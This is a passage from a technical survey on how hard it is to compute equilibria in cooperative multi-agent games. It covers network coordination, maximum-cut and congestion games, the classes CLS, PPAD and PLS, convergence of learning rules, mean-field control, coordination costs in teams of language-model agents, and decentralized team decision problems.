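where j runs over agent i's neighbours and Aᵢⱼ is the payoff table of the edge between i and j. Thirty agents with three actions have at most 435 edges with nine payoffs each, so 3,915 numbers describe the whole game, compared with about 206 trillion in the full table.

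These agents don't quite share a reward, because an agent earns nothing from edges between other agents. But a designer can pay every agent the total over all edges,

Φ(a) = Σ Aᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), with each edge counted once,

without changing anyone's incentives. To see why, suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to b. Edges that don't touch agent i pay the same as before, so Φ changes only through agent i's own edges:

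Φ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(a) = Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a).

If the other agents randomise, the equation holds for every combination of actions they might draw, so it also holds on average. An agent gains exactly as much from switching actions under one reward as under the other, so the two games have the same equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, make the same observation about games with larger groups instead of pairs. Finding an equilibrium when all agents receive Φ is therefore just as hard as finding one in a network coordination game.

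*Congestion games* have a similar property. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the penalty for using a resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose two drivers can each take road X or road Y. Road X takes 2 minutes for each car on it, and road Y always takes 3 minutes. If both drivers take X, each needs 4 minutes. If one switches to Y, that driver's time falls to 3 minutes.

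In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal found a function that changes by the same amount as a driver's own travel time when that driver switches roads. For each road, the function adds the delay with one car, the delay with two cars, and so on up to the actual number of cars. When both drivers take X, it equals 2 + 4 = 6. After one driver switches, it equals 2 + 3 = 5, so it falls by 1, as does that driver's time. If every driver's reward is the negative of this function, the game has a shared reward and the same equilibria as the original. Total travel time would not work in general as a replacement for this function, because the same switch reduces it by 3, from 8 to 5, while the driver's own time falls by only 1.

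### Maximum cut with four agents

The *maximum-cut problem* is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. In the game version, each node is an agent that chooses group A or B, and an edge adds its weight to the shared reward if its two agents choose differently. The agents could be radio transmitters with two channels, where neighbours interfere if they use the same one.

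Suppose four agents form a ring, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and each edge pays 1:

| Choices of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Edges that pay | Shared reward | Can one agent raise it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | None | 0 | Yes, to 2 |
| A, A, B, B | 2–3 and 4–1 | 2 | No |
| A, B, A, B | All four | 4 | No |

In the second row, each agent has one neighbour in its own group and one in the other. If an agent switches groups, it gains one edge and loses one, so the split is an equilibrium, although it earns half the best reward.

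The agents could still leave this split if one of them made a switch that doesn't change the reward. If agent 2 moves to B, the reward stays at 2, and agent 3 can then raise it to 4 by moving to A. But no such switch exists if the edges 2–3 and 4–1 are worth 3 each and the other two are worth 2 each. The split then has a reward of 6, any agent that switches alone lowers the reward to 5, and the best split has a reward of 10.

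A maximum-cut game also has an equilibrium in which every agent picks its group by tossing a fair coin, because an agent whose neighbours all do this expects the same reward from either group, whatever the network and the weights. Finding an equilibrium is therefore trivial if the agents may randomise. But finding the best split is NP-hard, as Richard Karp proved in 1972, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

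A planner can look for a deterministic equilibrium by letting one agent at a time switch whenever that raises the reward. This always stops, because each switch raises the reward and there are only finitely many splits. If all agents switch at once, the process may never stop. For example, starting from A, A, A, A in the ring, everyone moves to B, then everyone moves back. If every edge is worth 1, each one-agent switch adds at least 1 to the reward, so there are at most as many switches as edges.

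When weights have many digits, improvements can be much smaller relative to the total. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, describes the search as a neural network settling into a stable state. In some networks, settling takes exponentially many switches from most starting points, no matter which agent switches next. That alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Yannakakis points out that many versions of the simplex method for linear programming also take exponentially many steps in the worst case, yet other methods solve linear programs in polynomial time.

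### PPAD, PLS and CLS

NP-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm, but it doesn't suit the search for an equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists and, in a network coordination game, a proposed one is easy to check. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1991 result that such a problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP. If finding an equilibrium could settle every yes-or-no question in NP, equilibria would also serve as short proofs of the answer "no", and most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist.

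Computer scientists therefore group these search problems by the argument that guarantees a solution. In the typical problem for each class, a short program describes a space far too large to list, such as 2¹⁰⁰ points:

- **PPAD: follow a line to its end.** The program gives each point at most one predecessor and at most one successor. One known point has a successor but no predecessor. The line that starts there cannot loop back, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or the end or start of any other line.
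- **PLS: climb until nothing nearby is better.** The program gives each point a value and proposes a move to another point. The task is to find a point where the proposed move brings no improvement. One must exist, because values cannot keep rising through finitely many points.
- **CLS: climb smoothly.** The points fill a cube, and both the value and the proposed move change continuously with position. The task is to find a point where the move improves the value by at most a given tiny amount.

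Following the program step by step can take exponentially long in all three cases, and nobody has found a general shortcut. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

*Continuous Local Search* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2011) defined CLS and conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues disproved this by showing that CLS equals the overlap. They also showed that CLS contains exactly the problems gradient descent can solve on a bounded region. With two actions per agent, the equilibria of a network coordination game are the points where gradient ascent on the shared reward would stop, including saddle points.

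Finding an equilibrium in a network coordination game is in both PPAD and PLS because two different arguments guarantee that an equilibrium exists. John Nash's theorem for all finite games relies on a fixed point, which places the problem in PPAD. The shared reward rises whenever an agent switches to a better strategy, which places the problem in PLS. Researchers believe that neither class contains the other. If so, a problem in both cannot be complete for either, and finding an equilibrium under a shared reward should be easier than the hardest problems in PPAD or PLS.

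Finding an exact equilibrium can still be hard. Fearnley and colleagues explain that a fast algorithm for CLS, given one instance of a PPAD-complete problem and one of a PLS-complete problem, could always solve at least one of them. Pavel Hubáček and Eylon Yogev showed that CLS is hard if a certain cryptographic assumption holds. Neither argument proves unconditionally that CLS is hard, because all these problems would be easy if P = NP.

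### Any equilibrium, a deterministic one, or the best

The best joint action is a deterministic equilibrium, and a deterministic equilibrium is an equilibrium. The rows of this table therefore go from the easiest target to the hardest:

| What to find | Given the full table | In a network coordination game | In a maximum-cut game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, randomised or not | Scan for the largest entry | CLS-complete | Everyone tosses a coin |
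| A deterministic equilibrium | Scan for the largest entry | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
| The best joint action | Scan for the largest entry | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* (2011), Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding a deterministic equilibrium of a network coordination game is PLS-complete, by translating maximum cut into such a game. The same translation can't show that randomised equilibria are hard to find, because every player tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium of the translated game. They also showed that finding an equilibrium, randomised or not, is in both PPAD and PLS. They took this as a sign that the problem might be tractable, but left the question open.

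All of this hardness depends on the network having cycles. If the agents form a chain, a planner can start at one end and compute, for each action of the next agent, the highest reward that the agents before it can earn. For 30 agents with three actions each, the planner checks 29 × 9 = 261 combinations to find the best joint action.

### From groups of five to pairs

Babichenko and Rubinstein proved the first CLS-completeness result for games with shared rewards, but their proof needed payoffs that depend on five agents at once. The result also covers congestion games. The proof starts from the problem of finding where gradient descent stops on a square. Agents encode the two coordinates in binary, one agent per digit.

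This encoding creates unwanted equilibria. Moving from 7 to 8 changes the digits from 0111 to 1000, so four agents have to switch at once. None of them gains by switching alone, so the team can get stuck at a point that doesn't solve the original problem. Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore add a "veto player" that can make the move alone by overriding the last digits. Much of the proof consists of removing such equilibria. A designer who wants a team to avoid poor equilibria has a similar task, but can't invent both the agents and the payoffs.

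In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete even in network coordination games where agents interact only in pairs and each has two actions.

The reduction starts from the CLS-complete problem of finding a point where gradient descent would stop on a quadratic polynomial p whose variables lie between 0 and 1. The natural translation uses each agent's probability of playing action 1 as a variable, but it can't represent squared terms in p. Since every edge joins two different agents, Φ can contain products such as x₁x₂ but never x₁².

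Take the polynomial ½z² − 0.3z, whose minimum is at z = 0.3. One can replace z² by the product xy of two agents' probabilities, which gives the shared reward

0.3(x + y) − xy.

The agents earn 0.3 if exactly one of them plays action 1, −0.4 if both do, and 0 if neither does. In one equilibrium, both play action 1 with probability 0.3, which gives the answer directly. In the other two, one agent always plays action 1 and the other never does, so the two copies of z differ and neither equals 0.3. No choice of payoffs can eliminate such cases, because every common-payoff game has a deterministic equilibrium.

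Anagnostides and colleagues instead use the deterministic equilibria. They lay a fine grid over the region where p is defined. If no single step from a grid point lowers p, that point is close enough to a solution that a short calculation can turn it into an exact one. Finding such a point is a PLS problem, so an existing translation turns it into maximum cut. Any split that no single switch can improve then gives a solution.

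The final game combines both methods. Each node of the maximum-cut network becomes a block of agents, with two "control" agents that stand for the node's group and two copies of all the variables of p. With k nodes and m variables, this makes k(2m + 2) agents, plus one more to handle payoffs that depend on a single agent's action. The payoffs ensure that the two control agents in a block always use the same probability at equilibrium. There are then two cases:

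- **Some pair of control agents randomises.** Both must be indifferent between their actions. The payoffs are arranged so that this indifference cancels the term that would push the two copies in their block apart. If the copies still differed, at least one agent could gain by moving closer, so they must agree, and their common value solves the original problem.
- **No control agent randomises.** Their actions define a split of the maximum-cut network that no single switch can improve, and the grid method turns this split into a solution.

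Any kind of equilibrium the planner finds therefore gives a solution. Anagnostides and colleagues then translate network coordination games into traffic games, in which drivers choose routes and the delay on each road is proportional to the number of cars on it. Finding an equilibrium of these games is also CLS-complete.

This proof rules out a fast exact method for teams whose rewards come only from pairs of agents with two actions each, unless every problem in CLS can be solved quickly. The question was open before the proof. The result also applies to any richer description of a shared reward that can express these games, such as one that allows larger groups or arbitrary program code.

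### When agents can only sample the reward

For learning agents, which find out rewards only by trying joint actions, a lower bound holds without any unproved assumption. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) studies games that have a function like Rosenthal's, known as a potential. In the worst case, finding an exact equilibrium in such a game among n agents with two actions each requires looking up payoffs for at least 2^(c√n) joint actions, for some constant c > 0.

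The bound also holds for a shared reward, up to a factor of about n. One can find the potential at a joint action with at most n + 1 lookups by starting from a fixed joint action, switching one agent's action at a time, and adding up the changes in the switching agents' payoffs. A method that always found an equilibrium in a small number of trials for agents with a shared reward would therefore work in every potential game, with at most n + 1 times as many lookups.

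The paper's main theorem concerns how much agents must communicate when each knows only its own payoffs. It doesn't apply when all agents know the same payoff function, because each could then compute the same equilibrium without communicating, provided they all use the same algorithm and break ties the same way.

### Two agents with the same policy

Requiring agents to behave identically can make an equilibrium hard to find, even with two agents and a full payoff table. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) shows that in common-payoff games with two interchangeable agents, finding a *symmetric* equilibrium, where both agents use the same probabilities, is CLS-complete. An ordinary equilibrium is still easy to find in these games. Parameter sharing forces agents with identical observations to use the same probabilities.

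If both agents play action i with probability xᵢ, their expected reward is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the payoff when one plays i and the other plays j. This sum contains squares such as a₁₁x₁², because both agents' probabilities are now the same variable. In the game with two taxis, for example, the shared policy earned 1 + 2p(1 − p). Anagnostides and colleagues needed pairs of copies to imitate squares, but here the shared policy produces them directly.

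The symmetric equilibria are exactly the points where gradient ascent on this expression stops. Ghosh and Hollender prove that finding such a point is CLS-complete when the variables are probabilities that add up to 1. The difficulty grows with the number of actions, so a two-action game like the taxi game is easy. The difficulty also applies only to exact or extremely precise solutions, since gradient ascent finds moderately accurate ones in polynomial time.

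A single agent that forgets its earlier choices can face the same difficulty as a team. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't exchange data between them during the day. To learn what users like, it should show different content on different phones, but each copy must choose without knowing what the others show.

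To see the connection with networks, suppose chance picks one edge of a network coordination game. The agent chooses an action for one end, forgets it, and then chooses one for the other end. Each time, it knows only which node it is choosing for. If all edges are equally likely, its expected reward is Φ divided by the number of edges. Anagnostides and colleagues note that their theorem makes it CLS-complete to find a strategy the agent can't improve by changing its choice at a single node. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard.

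### Games with conflicting interests

When agents have different payoffs, finding an equilibrium can be hard even with the full payoff table. Yannakakis recounts that this problem is PPAD-complete for two players.

In networks, the difficulty depends on which games the edges contain. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss:

| Games on the edges | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
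| All zero-sum | Polynomial time |
| All common-payoff | CLS-complete |
| Some zero-sum, some common-payoff | PPAD-complete |
| Any two-player games | PPAD-complete |

Cai and Daskalakis proved the result for networks that mix common-payoff and zero-sum edges. They start from the fact that every two-player game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If one player earns 5 and the other earns 1, for example, each gets 3 from the common part, and the first gets another 2 at the second's expense. Two players joined by one edge of each kind could therefore play any two-player game. Since the network allows only one edge between two players, they give every player a twin and add payoffs that force the twins to use the same probabilities. The problem stays PPAD-complete even if the players form three groups, with common payoffs inside each group and zero-sum games between groups.

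An exact equilibrium is easier to find in a network of pure conflict than in one of pure common interest. In a zero-sum network, averaging the policies of two equilibria gives another equilibrium, and linear programming can find one. With a shared reward, averaging two equilibria does not always give another. In the channel-matching game, averaging "both play A" and "both play B" makes each robot choose A or B with equal probability, which is not an equilibrium.

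## Approximate equilibria, typical cases and very large teams

When agents share a reward, an equilibrium is hard to find only when high precision is required. A simple procedure quickly finds an ε-equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

### At most 1/ε changes

Suppose the shared reward always lies between 0 and 1. The agents start from any joint action, and one agent at a time switches its action if that switch alone would raise the reward by at least ε. Because the reward cannot exceed 1, there are at most 1/ε switches, however many agents there are. When the switching stops, no agent can gain ε or more by switching alone, so the joint action is an ε-equilibrium.

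A team of thirty agents with three actions each has 60 possible switches to check at every step. With ε = 0.01, the agents make at most 100 switches, so the procedure looks up at most about 6,000 rewards, a tiny fraction of the full payoff table.

The argument assumes that somebody can compute the reward of any joint action and find each agent's best switch. In a network coordination game, this only requires adding up the payoffs on edges. If rewards are random, the agents have to estimate them by repeating the same joint action. The average of 10,000 plays can still have a standard error of 0.005, so reliably detecting a gain of 0.01 takes tens of thousands of plays. In a sequential problem, an agent switches between whole policies. If it sees the full state, finding its best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, but with private observations it can be much harder.

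The precision also has to be moderate. Each extra decimal place multiplies the limit on switches by ten, so twenty decimal places allow up to 10²⁰ switches. An exact equilibrium can require that much precision when payoffs have many digits, so the procedure doesn't contradict the proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete.

The result can be far worse than the best joint policy. In the four-agent ring from the previous section, with edges worth 3 and 2, the procedure can stop at a split with a reward of 6 out of a possible 10. A smaller ε doesn't help, because that split is an exact equilibrium.

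In large teams, the guarantee can become almost meaningless. Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, and the reward is the share of edges whose two agents choose different groups. If everyone chooses A, the reward is 0. An agent that switches alone changes two of the 1,000 edges and raises the reward by 0.002. The worst possible joint action is therefore a 0.002-equilibrium, although alternating A and B around the ring would earn 1. A useful ε has to be smaller than one agent's effect on the reward, and that effect often shrinks as the team grows. If each agent's own payoff lies between 0 and 1, as is usual for games with a potential, the limit becomes about n/ε steps, which is still fast. Babichenko and Rubinstein give the limit in this form.

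### Approximation when payoffs differ

With separate payoffs the argument fails, because one agent's gain can be another's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, agents that keep switching to their best response cycle endlessly. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if every agent has two actions and plays separate two-player games with only three others. That constant was small and unknown. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas and Hollender, 2022) shows that an intermediate problem used in many such proofs is hard for every ε below 0.1, which gives explicit constants for the games too.

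The contrast is clearest for games on networks:

| Precision | Shared reward | Separate payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Small constant ε | At most about n/ε changes | PPAD-complete with many agents |
| Polynomially small ε | Polynomially many changes | PPAD-complete even with two agents |
| Exact | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete even with two agents |

### Learning rules that take exponentially long

A fast procedure exists under a shared reward, but a particular learning rule can still be slow. In *fictitious play*, each agent chooses the best response to the average of its partner's past actions, much like Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed two-agent games with a shared reward in which this takes extremely long. Their four-action version has these payoffs:

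| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 | Agent 2 plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 plays 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents start at a payoff of 1 and climb one step at a time. They reach 2 in round 2, 3 in round 4, 4 in round 11, 5 in round 38, 6 in round 174 and 7 in round 990. If each agent responded to its partner's current action instead, reaching 7 would take six switches.

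The delay comes from the record of earlier rounds. By round 174, agent 2's action 2 would have earned 815 points against everything agent 1 has played so far, while action 3 would have earned nothing. From then on, action 3 earns 7 per round and action 2 earns 6, so action 3 needs 816 rounds to overtake action 2. Each further step multiplies the delay. With ten actions per agent, the recursion in the proof gives more than 3 trillion rounds. However, the proof covers only very close approximations. With ten actions, ε can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, on payoffs of up to 19.

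A small change to a learning rule can remove such delays. In *regret matching*, an agent keeps a running total, for each action, of how much more it would have earned by always playing that action. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret matching can take exponentially many rounds with two agents and a shared reward, even if both start by choosing uniformly at random. The one good action may have a very negative total, and the agent doesn't try it until that total rises above zero. A variant called regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero after every round and needs at most about 1/ε⁴ rounds. *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana,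 2026) lowers this bound to about 1/ε² for agents that take turns.

### Guarantees for gradient training

Policy gradients use the partners' current policies, so the proof about fictitious play doesn't apply to them. There are also positive results. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) covers sequential games with a potential, including those with a shared reward, in which every agent sees the state. If each agent follows its own exact gradient, the agents reach an ε-equilibrium within

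16nγD²SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

steps. Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions, γ the discount factor, and D a number that measures how far the states the agents visit can differ from those they start in. With ten agents, 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the most favourable value D = 1, the limit is 720 billion steps. It grows only polynomially, but it is much too large to explain why training works in practice. Later work improved the dependence on ε and on the number of states. With sampled rewards and function approximation, *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) still needs about 1/ε⁵ samples.

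These guarantees also depend on how the policy represents probabilities. The 2021 result lets agents adjust probabilities directly. Neural policies usually pass scores through a softmax function, and then the gradient for the score of action a is

π(a) × (Q(a) − J),

where π(a) is the action's probability, Q(a) its expected reward and J the current average. An action with a probability of 0.1% therefore gets a push 500 times weaker than it would at 50%. If a good action becomes rare early in training, it can take very long to return.

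Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a), but the old scores still have to change before the agent uses the action again. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana cite a 2026 proof that a broad family of learning rules, called "follow the regularised leader", can take exponentially long in two-player potential games. In a one-shot game, a standard member of that family makes the same updates as natural policy gradient, so gradient training probably has exponentially slow cases too.

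Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, prove that this method needs only about 1/ε steps. But as *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (2024) points out, their bound holds only after an unknown number of steps. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a very long initial phase.

A better learning rule cannot avoid every such delay. If each agent knows only its own payoffs, Babichenko and Rubinstein's communication bounds from the previous section apply to all rules, however much computing power the agents have. In the worst case, the number of bits the agents must exchange grows exponentially with √n, even if they accept an exponentially small error. With a moderate ε, the n/ε argument applies again, so the bounds don't rule out fast gradient training to ordinary precision.

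### Small random changes to the payoffs

Worst-case games often stop being hard to solve when their payoffs change slightly. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice, lets an adversary choose a problem and then adds a little random noise to its numbers. *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) applies this method to finding a deterministic equilibrium, which is PLS-complete in the worst case.

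Their proof is a version of the 1/ε argument, with ε coming from the noise. Local search is slow only if it makes a long series of tiny improvements. Suppose each payoff gets an independent random offset, spread evenly over a range of width 0.01. The chance that a particular switch raises the reward by less than one millionth is then at most 1 in 10,000. For ten switches whose effects are independent of one another, the chance that all ten raise it by so little is at most 10⁻⁴⁰. Most of the proof shows that each series of switches has enough independent effects to keep the chance of any series making only tiny improvements small, even though there are many possible series.

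If every pair of agents shares an edge and each agent has a fixed number of actions, local search then almost always finds an exact deterministic equilibrium in polynomial time, regardless of the order in which agents switch actions. If some pairs have no edge, the bound on running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. A comparable result is unlikely for general two-player games because, as Boodaghians and colleagues recall, a fast smoothed algorithm for those games would make every problem in PPAD easy for randomised algorithms.

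The polynomial bounds are still large. For two actions per agent, one of them grows as n⁸ in the number of agents n, which is 10¹⁶ for 100 agents. Real rewards may also lack independent noise. For example, a program that gives the same bonus for every delivered box produces many exact ties.

For gradient training, the result suggests that the hardest games are rare, but the analysis covers only agents that switch one at a time between fixed actions and know the payoff of each switch. Noise in gradient estimates isn't a substitute for noise in the payoffs, because gradient noise changes from one step to the next while the game stays the same. The analysis also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one.

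### Teams that behave like a crowd

When a team has thousands of similar agents, a planner can often track proportions instead of individuals. In *mean-field control*, each agent's reward and movements depend on its own state and action and on the population's distribution over states and actions. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the randomness specific to each agent averages out. If no random shock hits everyone at once, the distribution changes predictably, and the planner faces a single-agent problem whose state is that distribution.

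*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) proves that for N agents, the error of this approximation is at most proportional to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many agents. This rate comes from ordinary sampling error. If each agent independently goes left with probability 1/2, the share that goes left typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points with 100 agents and by 0.5 with 10,000. The approximation also gets worse as the number of possible states grows. In *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the error bound grows with the square root of that number if rewards and movements depend on other agents' states but not their actions.

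The two-taxi example from the section on shared policies shows why the method suits large teams. Suppose N taxis share a reward of 1 + 4f(1 − f), where f is the fraction that drives to work. With two taxis, this is the original game. If every taxi tosses a fair coin to decide, the average reward is 2 − 1/N. The best possible reward is 2, so running the same policy loses 0.5 on average with two taxis but only 0.01 with a hundred.

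It disappears only because the taxis are interchangeable, so the reward depends on how many go to work and not on which ones. In the example from Kuba and colleagues, where particular agents had to choose 0 and the others 1, coin tosses became exponentially less likely to succeed as the team grew. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relaxes the assumption that all agents are interchangeable by dividing them into classes. But the averaging then happens within each class, and splitting 1,000 agents into 100 equal classes leaves only ten agents to average over in each.

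The reward must also change gradually with the proportions. If the taxis were paid only for an exact half-and-half split, a hundred coin tosses would succeed about 8% of the time, and larger fleets would do worse. The 2020 theorem further requires

γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1,

where L_P and L_Π measure how strongly an agent's movements and its policy react to changes in the population. With γ = 0.99, the product of the two brackets has to stay below about 1.01, so agents may hardly react to the crowd at all. The approximation may still work when this condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

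Mean-field control avoids equilibrium selection because one planner chooses the policy for everyone. The planner still has to find a good policy, now for a problem with a continuous state. Some methods estimate the population's distribution from a subset of agents, and *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that these methods have explicit error bounds.

### Coordination costs in teams of up to nine

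Teams of language models rarely fit the mean-field assumptions, even when all agents run the same model. In Avalon-M1's software teams, specialists read the lead engineer's record 15 times as often as another colleague's, so agents in different roles are not interchangeable.

Zarov and colleagues measured how much working time such teams spend on coordination, such as posting and reading messages, hiring, and using the shared archive. On long software and betting tasks, the share rose from 12% with a budget of one specialist to 27% with four and 30% with eight. They compared two models of the cost for a team of n agents, including the CEO:

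- If everyone talks to everyone, each agent spends a fraction c of its time on every colleague, so the share is c(n − 1).
- If communication follows a reporting tree, there are only n − 1 links in total, so the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n.

The tree model fits well and levels off at 32%. The fully connected model fits worse than a constant, and under its best fit, 22 agents would have no time left for other work. However, the data stop at nine agents, and the tree model's advantage depends partly on counting archive use as coordination.

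More agents don't always raise the score:

| Benchmark | One agent | Up to two hires | Up to four hires | Up to eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

On the coding benchmark, teams with up to two hires solved six more tasks than teams with up to eight. If that difference is more than chance, the larger team was not at an equilibrium for the benchmark score, because the CEO could have raised the score by stopping at two hires. Explaining such a failure to optimise does not require a hardness proof.

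Output also grew more slowly than team size. Lines of code rose in proportion to N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended tasks and 0.31 in tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer, which leave less for extra agents to write. These exponents somewhat understate the growth because N excludes the CEO.

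### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, an average of about 48,000 tokens per message. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a direct message.

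OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem, so the benefit of 10,000 agents is unknown. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours.

Computing an equilibrium was probably not the bottleneck. In a group this large, one agent that changes its approach will rarely decide whether the group finds a proof, so almost any division of the work is an approximate equilibrium. Having enough agents on an approach that can succeed matters more. Suppose only one of ten approaches works, and it takes 500 agents to carry it out. If nobody is working on it, no agent gains by switching to it alone, and the group is stuck at a poor equilibrium until somebody moves 500 agents to it together.

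OpenAI made several such moves from outside the groups. It gave groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. After the result on fluids without viscosity, it moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

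## The difficulty of planning when agents see different things

Two agents are enough to make a team hard to plan for if each sees something the other doesn't, because each agent's plan has to work for everything its partner might have seen. An approximate equilibrium can still be easy to find, but the best joint policy usually isn't.

### Two robots and two lifts

Suppose two robots each carry a load that is equally likely to be light or heavy, and each knows only its own load. Each takes the left or the right lift. One lift can carry both robots unless both loads are heavy, and a second trip wastes power. The robots therefore earn a shared reward of 1 if they take different lifts when both loads are heavy and the same lift in the other three cases. Otherwise they earn 0.

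A controller that knew both loads could treat the four cases separately and always earn 1, but each robot knows only its own load. If robot 1 takes the left lift with a light load, robot 2 must take the left lift with either load, because robot 1 can't tell whether robot 2's load is light or heavy. Robot 1 must then also take the left lift with a heavy load, because robot 2's load might be light. But then the robots ride together when both loads are heavy, which fails. Every pair of plans fails in at least one of the four cases, so the best average is 0.75, which the robots can earn by always taking the left lift.

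### One decision each

With more observations, these chains of consequences become hard to work out. Suppose two agents each see a randomly chosen country on a map, but not the other's country, and each names one of three colours. They succeed if they name the same colour for the same country and different colours for neighbouring countries. For any other pair of countries, every answer counts as a success. An agent that sees France doesn't know whether its partner sees France, Spain or Poland, so its answer has to fit all of them. So the agents can succeed every time only if three colours are enough for the whole map, and deciding whether they are is NP-complete.

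In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied the general problem of deciding whether two distant agents can reach compatible decisions without communicating. The problem is easy when each agent has two possible actions, as in the lift example, because ruling out one action forces the other. It is NP-complete even if only one agent has three.

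*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) extended this to the *team decision problem*, in which the agents want the best average result even if they can't always succeed. Each agent sees only its own observation and acts once. The input lists the probability of each pair of observations and, for each of those pairs, the loss from every pair of actions. Finding the best pair of plans is NP-hard even with two agents, two actions each, and losses that are always 0 or 1.

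In 2001, Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern proved a similar result for common-payoff games in which chance moves first and each player then moves once. Deciding whether some joint strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete when the problem's size is measured by the number of positions in the game tree. The problem therefore remains hard even with the whole tree written out, unlike the same problem in a one-shot game without private observations, which is easy given the full payoff table.

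The team decision problem has the same structure as a network coordination game. If δᵢ(yᵢ) is the action agent i takes after observation yᵢ, the expected reward of two agents is

Σ P(y₁, y₂) × u(y₁, y₂, δ₁(y₁), δ₂(y₂)),

summed over all pairs of observations. Each term depends on one choice by each agent, just as each edge of a network depends on two nodes. Two robots with 100 possible observations each therefore amount to a network with 200 nodes. The procedure with at most 1/ε changes still finds an approximate equilibrium quickly, because each robot can improve its response to one observation at a time. As Tsitsiklis and Athans point out, the difficulty is that no simple test shows whether plans that neither agent can improve alone are also the best for the team.

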